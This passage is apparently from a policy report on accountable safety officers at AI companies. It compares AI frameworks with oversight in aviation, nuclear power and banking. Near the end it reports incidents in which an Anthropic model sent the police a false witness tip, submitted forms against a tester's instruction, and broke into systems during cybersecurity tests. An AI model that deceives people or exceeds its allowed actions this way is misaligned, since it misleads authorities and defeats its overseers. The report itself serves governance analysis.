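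A manager who has to ask someone else to pay for inspections can blame missed inspections on a lack of money. Controlling the budget removes that excuse. An AI company's accountable officer would need computing power as well as money, because thorough testing uses chips that the research and product teams also want. The officer would also need time, because a company can pay for excellent tests and still schedule the release before anyone has read the results.

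The weakness is that whoever controls an airline's money also has to worry about its profits. Aviation accepts this and adds other people to support the accountable manager. The airline must nominate someone to keep it in compliance with the rules, and that person answers to the accountable manager. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also provides for a safety manager who can take safety data to the accountable manager before a decision. The accountable manager therefore gets specialist advice but cannot blame the specialists for the decision. This compromise is workable, but it depends on the accountable manager listening to the advice.

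### Stopping unsafe work and withholding approval

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires hospitals that use radioactive materials on patients to appoint a radiation safety officer. Under its *§ 35.24 Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program*, the officer agrees in writing to be responsible for the hospital's radiation protection programme. The officer may delegate tasks to associates, but not the authority or the responsibility. A temporary replacement with the same qualifications may serve for up to 60 days a year.

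The rule also places duties on the hospital. It must give the officer "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to identify problems, get them corrected, stop unsafe operations and check that the corrections worked. A hospital that gives the job to an overworked junior employee and then ignores them is therefore itself in breach. This helps protect officers from being scapegoated, because investigators have to examine the authority and resources the hospital provided as well as the officer's conduct.

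The European Union's 2001 directive on medicines requires a drug manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person permanently at its disposal. This person must normally have a university degree in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine or chemistry and at least two years of practical experience. A batch of medicine must stay in quarantine and cannot go on sale until a Qualified Person certifies in a register that the company made and checked it according to the law and the medicine's authorisation.

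The radiation safety officer has to step in to stop work, whereas a batch of medicine can't be released until the Qualified Person signs for it. This makes a big difference under pressure, because interrupting busy, confident colleagues takes some courage. When their work needs the Qualified Person's signature, the colleagues have to come and make their case, and a Qualified Person who is unsure can wait to sign.

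An AI company could use both a required signature and a power to stop work. A signature suits releasing a model or starting to use it inside the company, because each is a distinct event with a date. Somebody also needs the power to halt a training run or a long test, since either may go wrong at any hour. The signature would mean less than it does for medicines, though, because an officer signing off a frontier model would often have to judge whether the tests were any good. A Qualified Person checks a batch of medicine against specifications that regulators have already approved. EU guidance leaves some discretion over unexpected departures from the approved process, but only if the medicine still meets those specifications.

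### Who was in charge on the Deepwater Horizon

The power to stop work is of little use if people don't know who has it. On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig that Transocean owned and was operating for BP. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

The rig had two commanders. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, and the master, or captain, was in charge while it was moving and in an emergency. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) traces this arrangement to a clerical error in the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered. When the explosions came, the rig was both attached to the well and plainly in an emergency, and command did not pass to the master at once.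 The master asked the installation manager for permission to activate the emergency disconnect system, which was meant to seal the well and release the rig from it, because he did not know he already had the authority to do so.

Transocean's staff had given little thought beforehand to who would be in charge in an emergency. The Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010) reports that a witness named Johnson, asked about the importance of knowing this, replied, "It never occurred to me to ask." The inquiry's chairman, Captain Hung Nguyen, thought the confusion went further. gCaptain, a shipping news site, quotes him comparing the operation to a three-legged stool made up of the installation manager, the master and BP's representative on board.

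Clear command might have saved some seconds without saving the rig. By the time the master asked for permission, another crew member had already tried to activate the disconnect system, and the signal never left the control panel. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, contractors violated safety rules, U.S. inquiry finds* (2011) also reports that the final inquiry found the device on the seabed could not have sealed the well, because the drill pipe had buckled out of reach of its blades. The Coast Guard concluded only that the confusion "may have impacted" the decision to disconnect.

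A less famous failure on the bridge may have mattered more. When several gas alarms went off, nobody shut down the main engines, which were a possible source of ignition. The bridge crew could have done it by hand, but Transocean had given them no training or procedures on when to do so. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

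### What offshore rules now require

American offshore regulators responded by separating the power to stop work from the power to restart it. Everyone on an offshore facility, including contractors, has the authority to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone they tell to stop must do so immediately. The Federal Register (2013), the US government's official journal, contains the rule and the regulator's reasons for it, and the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, has the current text.

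The holder of Ultimate Work Authority alone decides whether the danger has passed and work can restart, and must record the decision in writing. In an emergency, the holder may take whatever action they judge most effective. The company must make sure everybody on board always knows who holds the authority, including when it passes to someone else. If several rigs or vessels are working together, one person must hold it over the whole operation.

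A rule like that last one would have suited Anthropic's cybersecurity tests because it would have made one person responsible for each test, on both Anthropic's systems and the outside firm's. That person might still have missed the open internet connection, but could not have assumed that the other company was checking.

Some commenters on the draft rule wanted the programme to stay voluntary because workers in past accidents had hesitated to use their authority to stop work, fearing reprisals. The regulator made the programme compulsory, required training and banned reprisals. The ban probably helps, but an unpopular decision will still be uncomfortable to make. Another commenter wanted the immediate supervisor to decide when to restart. The regulator refused because the holder of Ultimate Work Authority is responsible for safety across the whole facility. However, that person may be under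 pressure to resume drilling, and the rule does not require a second opinion.

The offshore trigger, imminent danger, would also need changing for AI. A drilling crew can often see or measure such danger, but a model that has just crossed a capability threshold may look the same as it did the day before, and no particular person may be at immediate risk. If staff could stop work only when harm was imminent, they would seldom feel entitled to do so. It would be better to let them stop a run whenever a required safeguard or test is missing, which they can check without predicting a disaster.

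### One holder or several

Offshore, only one person can hold Ultimate Work Authority at a time. Because crews rotate, several companies asked the regulator to let them name a position instead of an individual, and it agreed. A hospital has one radiation safety officer, who may have associates. A drug maker may employ several Qualified Persons, but one of them has to sign for each batch.

British banks have more freedom. The FCA lets a firm give a prescribed responsibility to several people jointly or divide it between them, but its responsibilities map must record the reasons and show how the arrangement works. The Australian regulators, APRA and ASIC, decline in their guidance to set a number of accountable persons. They warn that registering many less senior people can dilute accountability, and that registering only a few executives may leave them answering for areas they do not run in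 practice.

There are decent arguments for having more than one officer. Few people can judge both whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and whether it could break into a bank. Officers also take holidays and fall ill, and one may be easier to wear down than two. A company could divide the work by type of risk, with one officer deciding on biology and another on cyber attacks. The danger lies where their duties meet, as it did on the Deepwater Horizon. Its commanders each had sole charge in certain conditions, and the trouble came when those conditions overlapped. An AI company with one officer for testing and another for released models could have a similar problem with a model that its own engineers were using every day before release.

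Joint responsibility for the same decision creates a different problem, because each officer may rely on the other to have read the evidence. A second signature adds some protection if both officers must agree before a model goes ahead, since either can then stop it. But if both must agree to stop, one reluctant officer can keep the work going. An AI company that wants two officers should therefore require both signatures to proceed and only one to halt. It should still name one of them to explain the decision afterwards, to avoid the problem of many hands.

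### Independence from the people who want to proceed

An officer with all the necessary formal powers may still not use them if the people who want the release also decide the officer's future. British banks deal with this partly by making someone else responsible for protecting that independence. Three of the FCA's prescribed responsibilities are to safeguard the independence of the risk, compliance and internal audit functions. Firms usually give these to non-executive directors, such as the chair of the board's risk committee, so a named director has a duty to notice if the chief executive puts pressure on the head of risk.

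EU banking law restricts dismissal more directly. Under the Capital Requirements Directive, a bank may not remove its head of risk without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role, and the head of risk must have direct access to that board. The EU's data protection law similarly bars employers from dismissing or penalising data protection officers for doing their job, and requires that these officers report to the highest level of management. Such rules make it harder to remove an officer whom management finds inconvenient, though a determined employer can give another reason, such as a reorganisation. If the board must approve the dismissal, people outside management at least hear the reason first.

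Pay can influence an officer without anyone making a threat. The Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to pay risk and compliance staff for meeting their own objectives, regardless of how well the businesses they check perform. In Australia, a firm must hold back at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay for at least four years, unless the amount is below A$50,000, and must cut variable pay if the person fails in their obligations. APRA and ASIC intend this to make executives think about the longer-term effects of their decisions.

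Deferring pay may work less well for the accountable officer of an AI company, because these companies tend to pay senior staff largely in shares. An officer who delays a release may lower the value of those shares, even if the delay was right. Holding the shares back for four years ties the officer's pay to the share price for longer, which could discourage a reckless release but could equally discourage a costly pause. Paying this officer mostly in cash would be simpler, but it might make it hard to recruit anyone good, since colleagues of similar standing could become far richer.

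Independence also conflicts with aviation's approach of giving the duty to whoever controls the money. A chief executive can stop any work and fund any measure, but also has the most to gain from a release. A head of safety may not have that interest, but may also lack a budget and standing. One possible solution is to give a separate officer a protected budget and a legal right to halt work, so that neither requires the chief executive's approval each time. The chief executive would remain accountable for ensuring that the officer can do the job.

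### A sample statement of responsibilities

No AI company has published this statement. It is a sketch of how one might combine the rules above.

> *Statement of responsibilities: Chief Safety Officer*
>
> [Name] holds this post from [date]. [Name] is the deputy and has the same powers whenever the officer is absent.
>
> The officer must ensure that the company complies with every capability threshold in its frontier safety framework and every operating limit on its models. This covers training, testing, internal use and release, including work by contractors. The officer may delegate tasks but remains accountable for them. The head of security answers for protecting model weights, and the officer must confirm that this protection is in place before signing.
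>
> The officer may stop any training run, test or use of a model without asking permission. Nobody may release a model or begin using it internally until the officer has certified in writing that it meets the framework. Stopped work may restart only when the officer agrees, or when the board overrides the officer and records its reasons.
>
> The officer controls a budget for staff and testing and a reserved share of computing power. Only the board may reduce them.
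>
> The officer reports to the board's safety committee and meets it regularly without other executives present. Only the board may dismiss the officer or set the officer's pay, which does not depend on revenue, release dates or the share price. The officer may propose changes to a threshold but may not approve them.
>
> Signed: [officer], [chair of the board]

A company would probably resist the reserved computing power most, because those chips will sometimes sit idle while researchers wait for them. Barring the officer from approving changes to thresholds keeps the person who applies a threshold from also setting it. The board would still need outside advice to judge the officer's proposals well.

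### Five tests for the post

A company can give someone an impressive title and leave out most of this. Five tests help tell whether the post is more than a title.

1. Named. On any given day, can staff and outsiders find out which person holds the post, and who takes over if that person is away? A committee does not pass.
2. Scoped. Does a written statement set out which thresholds and limits the officer answers for, and does somebody answer for all the others? The wording should make the officer ensure a result, since a duty to oversee or advise is much easier to satisfy.
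3. Empowered. Can the officer stop work alone, and do both the officer and the staff know it? The master of the Deepwater Horizon had the authority to disconnect the rig and would still have failed this test.
4. Resourced. Does the officer have the people, computing power, information and time to find a breach before a release, without having to ask for them from the team that wants to release?
5. Independent. Could anyone who would lose from a halt dismiss the officer, cut the officer's pay or rewrite the threshold without the agreement of people outside management?

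## Who holds the role at AI companies now

None of the leading AI companies has published an arrangement that passes all five tests. Anthropic comes closest, with an officer whose duties it publishes. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides after hearing from a committee. Most other developers mention only councils, leadership teams or unnamed executives.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

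The post goes back to the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, when, as GovAI recounts, the company committed to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic describes the officer as a designated member of staff who is responsible for implementing the policy. It lists six duties, and adds that there may be others:

- proposing updates to the policy when it needs them
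- approving decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, to see that they fit the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that the company may have broken the policy
- making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies

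The officer's most important duty is approving decisions. After colleagues have checked a draft risk report for weak points, it goes to the chief executive and the officer, who together "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The policy does not cover what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. If both must approve, the officer can block a release by refusing to sign, much as a Qualified Person can at a drug company. If the chief executive's view prevails, the officer is only an adviser. The word "approving" suggests that both must approve, but one word is weak support for an officer in a real dispute. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Sharma (2026) similarly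 asks what happens when management, the board and the trust disagree.

One kind of decision does need approval from the board and the trust. Anthropic may conclude that AI poses a high risk across the industry but argue that its own models add little to the risk that competitors' models pose anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both bodies must explicitly approve the risk report. This is a good rule, because any company that wants to carry on can make the same argument. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role. It will probably be the chief executive and the officer, who can avoid the extra approval by concluding that the models are safe enough in themselves.

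The trust also has some control over outside review. It must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company, and since April 2026 it has been able to request a review of any risk report. Reviews can achieve less because reviewers receive the report after the chief executive and the officer have made their decision, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. The company hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require it. A different outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

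The officer's scope is fairly clear, though narrower than the title suggests. The policy covers catastrophic risks, and Anthropic handles legal requirements beyond it in other documents. The officer's six duties don't cover those requirements, or operating limits such as the isolation of test networks. The officer also has no stated power to halt a training run alone. An officer who became worried during a run could refuse the next approval, but would need someone else's agreement to stop the run immediately.

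### The person in the post

Anthropic's policy does not name the officer. In 2024 AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reported that co-founder Jared Kaplan was taking over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. By November 2026 NDTV was identifying McCandlish as the officer, so he appears to hold the post today, presumably after a second handover. The policy's changelog mentions corrections of typing errors but not a second handover. A British bank would have to name the holder on its responsibilities map, and Anthropic could name its officer in one line.

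McCandlish is also chief architect. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), the chief architect reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. She also chairs the board. Kaplan, the chief science officer, helps oversee the development of Anthropic's main models. The company has thus twice given the post to someone with a senior technical job building the models the officer must judge. Such a person understands the evidence, and researchers can't easily put them off with weak answers. But they also have to find fault with their colleagues' work, and sometimes with their own.

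McCandlish has a large financial stake in Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists McCandlish's holding after the company's November stock market listing as about 240 million shares, including options and unvested shares. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the value of that holding by about $240 million. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. McCandlish would still keep about $48 million of each $240 million gain, and the pledged shares may also be an incentive, since people who plan to give money away usually want to have more to give.

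McCandlish is also one of the seven founders who decide how to use a special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express reports that each founder has one vote. This power and a founder's wealth make McCandlish unusually hard to intimidate, while an ordinary employee who refused to approve a release might lose a career over it. The protection comes from being a founder, because the policy itself does not restrict dismissal or shield the officer's pay. A successor from outside the founding group would have neither the votes nor the fortune.

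A decision from May 2025, when Kaplan was the officer, gives some idea of how the post works in practice. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, might help a novice make a biological weapon, so it released the model under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Kaplan as saying that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it was unsure. Earlier that month, Kaplan had also told the magazine that Anthropic really did not want to affect customers. Neither remark is objectionable, and the decision was careful, but the safeguards were ready in time for the launch. The decision would be harder if a model were finished and customers were waiting while the safeguards needed another three months.

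### Could Anthropic's officer afford a delay?

Sharma suggests that boards find this out in advance by having the finance chief work out what a 90-day delay would cost. Figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* allow a rough version of that calculation for Anthropic. The company had committed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. That averages $11 billion to $16 billion every 90 days. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

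The actual bill for a delay would be different, because the payments will not fall evenly and existing models would keep earning money. The company could also permanently lose customers. Still, Anthropic could evidently survive a 90-day delay. However, none of this money is set aside for one, which makes the officer's job harder. The duty to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" is useful, but it is weaker than the control over budgets that aviation rules give an airline's accountable manager. The officer's time is also scarce. When Kaplan took over in 2024, Anthropic was hiring a head of responsible scaling, which suggests that it did not expect a founder with another senior job to do all the work.

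### Who oversees Anthropic's officer

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published in The Standard in October 2026, lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan comes from an industry in which a named person must sign off on each batch of medicine before its release. A trust can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, describes the trust as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees.

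On paper this is stronger than what most companies have. But Mowshowitz argues that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If that is right, the officer belongs to the group that can overrule the officer's own overseers. Shareholders are unlikely to step in. Sharma points out that outside investors can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year and keep that stake until the lawsuit ends.

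### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The framework also allows OpenAI's leadership to decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster".

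OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a stronger role for the board's Safety and Security Committee, then chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the framework's thresholds. Anthropic's policy gives no committee of directors such an explicit power. HeadTopics' *Anthropic impulsa IA autoevolutiva ante alertas de riesgos catastróficos* reports that Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher, has since joined OpenAI's board. His presence should make the board harder to satisfy with a thin summary. But directors do not work at the company every day, and they can halt a release only if they hear about it in time.

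OpenAI's arrangement meets some of the five tests much better than others. Sam Altman is publicly known as the chief executive and has ample power and resources, but he also has the most to explain to investors if a launch is late. The advisory group is better placed to judge the evidence on its own merits, but it can only make recommendations, and the leadership it advises appoints its members.

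The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back a model in late September 2026 after poor results in safety tests. The newspaper attributed the decision only to OpenAI, so the advisers may have persuaded Altman, or he may have needed no persuading. The difference matters for judging the arrangement, because a restraint that depends on the chief executive's agreement could fail the first time he disagrees.

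### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches an early-warning threshold triggers a response plan, which goes for approval to bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or a Google-wide compliance council. In April 2025 the company identified Shane Legg, a co-founder, as leader of the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim and Helen King as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council. The words "such as" leave open which council would approve a given plan, and therefore which of these people would have to explain a bad decision.

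Meta's February 2025 framework gives the decision to "a leadership team", which can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. It does not identify the members. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, leaves the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme "or their delegates". Although the framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight, allowing delegates is a weakness. An executive may sensibly pass a task to someone junior, but the framework seems to let the executive pass on the decision too, and after a breach each could blame the other.

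The approach at xAI, Elon Musk's company, is in one respect the closest to British banking. Its draft framework of February 2025 proposed a "risk owner" for each main area of risk, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. Dividing the work this way would make good use of specialists. But the draft did not name the owners or give them the power to stop a release, which would leave them mainly providing updates.

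### Chinese developers

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments, but none is among the twelve companies whose frameworks researchers usually compare. The fullest Chinese document comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, which published a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. Its thresholds compare well with those in the American frameworks. However, it is a general guide for developers and does not name anyone at the laboratory who is accountable if one of the laboratory's own models crosses a line.

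The table sets the main arrangements side by side. The dates matter because companies revise these documents often.

| Company and document | Who decides | Who can override | Is the person publicly named? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | No stated procedure, but the board and trust must approve decisions that lean on comparisons with competitors | The post is public, but the policy does not name its holder | Board, trust and outside reviewers |
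| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The board and its safety committee | The chief executive is, a delegate is not | The board's safety committee |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | One or more councils | Not specified | Leaders of two councils, but no single decision-maker | AGI Safety Council |
| Meta, February 2025 | A leadership team | Not specified | No | Internal reviewers |
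| Microsoft, February 2025 | Executive officers or their delegates | Not specified | No | Internal audit and the board |
| xAI, draft of February 2025 | Not specified, though each main risk has an owner | Not specified | No | xAI itself |

Outsiders may soon see more of how these arrangements work. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models that its employees have, so they could verify safety practices and report incidents, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Evaluators with that access might notice when a company ignores its officer, but they would still have no vote on the release.

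### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of these documents. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, developed 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. The researchers scored twelve frameworks on every criterion and published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

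Scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored 0%, and the paper found that only Anthropic documented such a post. Seven companies also scored 0% for involving internal audit, the department that in most large companies checks whether managers do what they have promised. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

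These scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. For example, it could have a forceful safety chief whom it never mentions in its framework. The scorers also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment, and that they looked more for whether a commitment was present than for how good it was. Anthropic's 34% is out of date because the company has since rewritten its policy. But a zero for not mentioning a safety officer is hard to attribute to the scoring method. The omission matters for accountability even if such an officer exists, because outsiders cannot hold someone to a duty they have never heard of.

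More encouragingly, a company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, though only 28% on analysing risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. That seems right, so a lack of methods is no excuse for not writing down who has to decide. Yet the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that some of the leading companies' newer frameworks still leave this unclear.

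### People leave these posts often

Anthropic's post seems to have changed hands twice in about two years. The equivalent work at OpenAI has had less continuity. Aleksander Madry, the first head of its preparedness team, moved to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also moved on by mid-2025. Altman advertised the job that December and announced in February 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI, went the other way and now leads alignment research at Anthropic, according to Observer.

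Not all of this turnover is a bad sign. The companies are growing fast, and good people get other offers. Leike did complain when he left that safety had come second to products, but others have just changed jobs. But a threshold decision can take months to prepare, and it can take longer to show that it was wrong. If the head of the team has left by then, the successor can truthfully say that a predecessor made the decision. McCandlish's return at Anthropic at least brings back someone who knows the history. The other companies would need something like the handover notes that British banks must provide, and none of the frameworks described here requires them.

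### The case for leaving the decision with the chief executive

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, though companies seldom make it at length. A decision to release a model involves more than its dangers. Anthropic must explain in its risk reports whether the benefits justify the risks, and sometimes how its models compare with competitors'. A safety officer may know little about the hospitals that want to use the model or a rival that is about to launch a worse one. The chief executive is supposed to know about all of this, and can also find the money and staff to fix a problem. OpenAI's rule against filibusters reflects another practical concern. A committee that never finishes its advice could hold up a decision indefinitely without taking responsibility for it.

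Anthropic also bases its argument on the founders themselves, describing the seven in its filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that cost them money. The argument has some merit, because a founder with secure control can refuse a profitable release more easily than a hired manager whom shareholders might replace. But the same control also protects a founder who goes ahead with the release, and investors have to take the founders' character on trust.

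Most of this case supports giving the chief executive the power to stop a release and the duty to explain one, but it offers much less support for letting the chief executive override the safety officer's objection without anyone else's agreement. Sharma imagines a launch that the safety team wants to delay after the company has promised customers delivery and reserved the computing power. The chief executive's wide view of the business is then part of the problem, because it includes the revenue target the company would miss by delaying.

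A company could keep nearly all the advantages by sending only those disputes to the board. The likely objection is that directors are too slow and know too little about the technology. That objection would be weak coming from Anthropic, whose policy already sends some of the hardest release decisions to both the board and the trust.

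## What happens when a limit is passed

A release can usually wait a few days while directors settle a dispute over it, but a breach may begin at night in a test that nobody is watching. The company has to notice it, decide that it counts as a breach, stop the activity and tell the people affected. It must also record what happened, repair the fault and confirm the repair before work restarts. Any of these steps can be delayed by hours or months, especially if everyone assumes that the next one is somebody else's job.

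### How soon a nuclear plant must report

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, an American nuclear plant that declares an emergency must tell state or local agencies and then immediately tell the NRC, no more than an hour after the declaration. In all but the mildest class of emergency, the plant must also switch on a system that sends reactor data to the NRC.

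Less serious events have deadlines of four or eight hours. A plant has four hours to report that it has begun a shutdown that its technical specifications require, and eight hours to report serious damage to one of its main safety barriers. The four-hour deadline also applies when a plant plans a press release about a safety event or tells another government agency about one, so the NRC should rarely have to learn of such an event from the news.

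Operators often have to make the first call before they understand the problem. During the event, they must immediately report anything that gets worse, whether their response is working, and any plant behaviour they do not understand. The NRC can ask them to keep the phone line open throughout. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* requires a written report within 60 days of discovery. Operators must also telephone about events that happened up to three years before they discovered them.

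AI companies would benefit from a similar duty to report what they do not yet understand. Finding out what a model did is often easier than finding out why, so a company that waits for a full explanation may delay its report by weeks.

Reporting too much also has drawbacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reports of events with little or no safety significance. A regulator that received a report of every odd thing an AI model did would struggle to pick out the serious ones. But the NRC decided which reports it could do without, and the plants could not stop making them on their own.

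### Breaking a rule in an emergency

Following a rule is sometimes more dangerous than breaking it, so the regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets a nuclear plant depart from its licence or technical specifications in an emergency. The departure must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect the public, and there must be no obvious permitted action that would protect people adequately.

Under the next paragraph of the regulation, 50.54(y), the lowest-ranking person who can approve this is a licensed senior operator, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. Senior operators work shifts in the plant, so approval doesn't have to wait for an executive. They also hold a personal licence from the NRC that they could lose. A newer set of reactor rules in the eCFR has the same conditions but also lets a "generally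 licensed" reactor operator give approval.

The plant then has one hour to tell the NRC, the shortest deadline for anything less than a declared emergency. The NRC hears about a deliberate departure from the rules sooner than about many equipment failures. This works well because staff can get an exception quickly when safety depends on it but cannot keep it secret.

An AI company could adopt nearly the same rule. Suppose an intruder is copying a model's weights, and the fastest way to trace the intruder is to connect another model to a network it normally may not access. The accountable officer, or a deputy on duty, should be able to allow that at once and tell the board within the hour. Finishing a test without the required monitoring to meet a Thursday launch date would not qualify, because it would protect only the schedule. That would require an override from the board.

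### Anthropic's missed requirements in 2024

Anthropic's October 2024 review of its scaling policy listed two lapses besides the late tests and the ones not designed to establish a safety buffer. The company had replaced some of the tasks it used to measure how well a model works on its own but had not updated the policy, although one reading of the rules required an update. Some tests had also left out basic ways to improve a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

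The missing techniques were arguably the most serious lapse, because leaving them out can make a model look weaker than it is and put it on the wrong side of a threshold. A three-day delay does little harm if the results are right. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had underestimated its models by much, and it had disclosed the gaps in its internal report on their capabilities.

For three of the four lapses, Anthropic's remedy included a change to the policy. It extended the interval between tests, clarified the wording about the tasks, and added a note about the buffer. For the fourth, the missing techniques, it relied on changing its practice by keeping track of such gaps. More generally, it concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

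No named person answered publicly for the lapses. The account uses "we" throughout, although the company had committed a year earlier to having a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer may well have explained everything to the board in private, and it would have been silly to make a public example of someone over three days. But outsiders could not tell who had decided that the lapses were harmless, or whether the same person should have prevented them.

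In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting noncompliance that makes it easier for staff to raise such problems by letting them ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is sensible because people often notice something odd well before they are ready to accuse a colleague of breaking a rule.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was having the model invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model wrote, as though it were a witness, that it remembered someone matching the description near a street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a suspect. The police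 website's filters treated the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

Whether the model broke an operating limit is debatable. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. The main fault may therefore lie in the instructions. The same model more clearly broke a limit in another case that Anthropic disclosed at the same time. Testers had asked it to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it predicted one more confirmation page.

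Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Detection took 72 of the 81 days between the tip and Anthropic's report to the police.

Anthropic had come close to searching the right transcripts much earlier. On 23 July, five days after the tip, it began searching the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for unauthorised access, and it stopped all such tests the same day. But the false tip came from a different kind of test, which the search did not cover. The search also missed a batch of transcripts from the cybersecurity tests. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a later search found a break-in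 from January 2026, earlier than any of the three that Anthropic had disclosed in July.

A narrow search was reasonable in the first few days, when speed mattered most. After that, somebody needed to ask which other tests could reach the internet. An officer accountable for every operating limit would have had a strong reason to ask, but one accountable only for cybersecurity tests might have stopped where Anthropic did.

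Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved government bodies and notified each agency. Neither Anderson nor the other reporters identified anyone at the company who answered for the test or the delay. They attributed every explanation to Anthropic, and the police also addressed their complaint to the company. Philadelphia's officials met with Anthropic's representatives but still had no way of knowing whose job it had been to notice the problem.

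### Reporting deadlines for AI incidents

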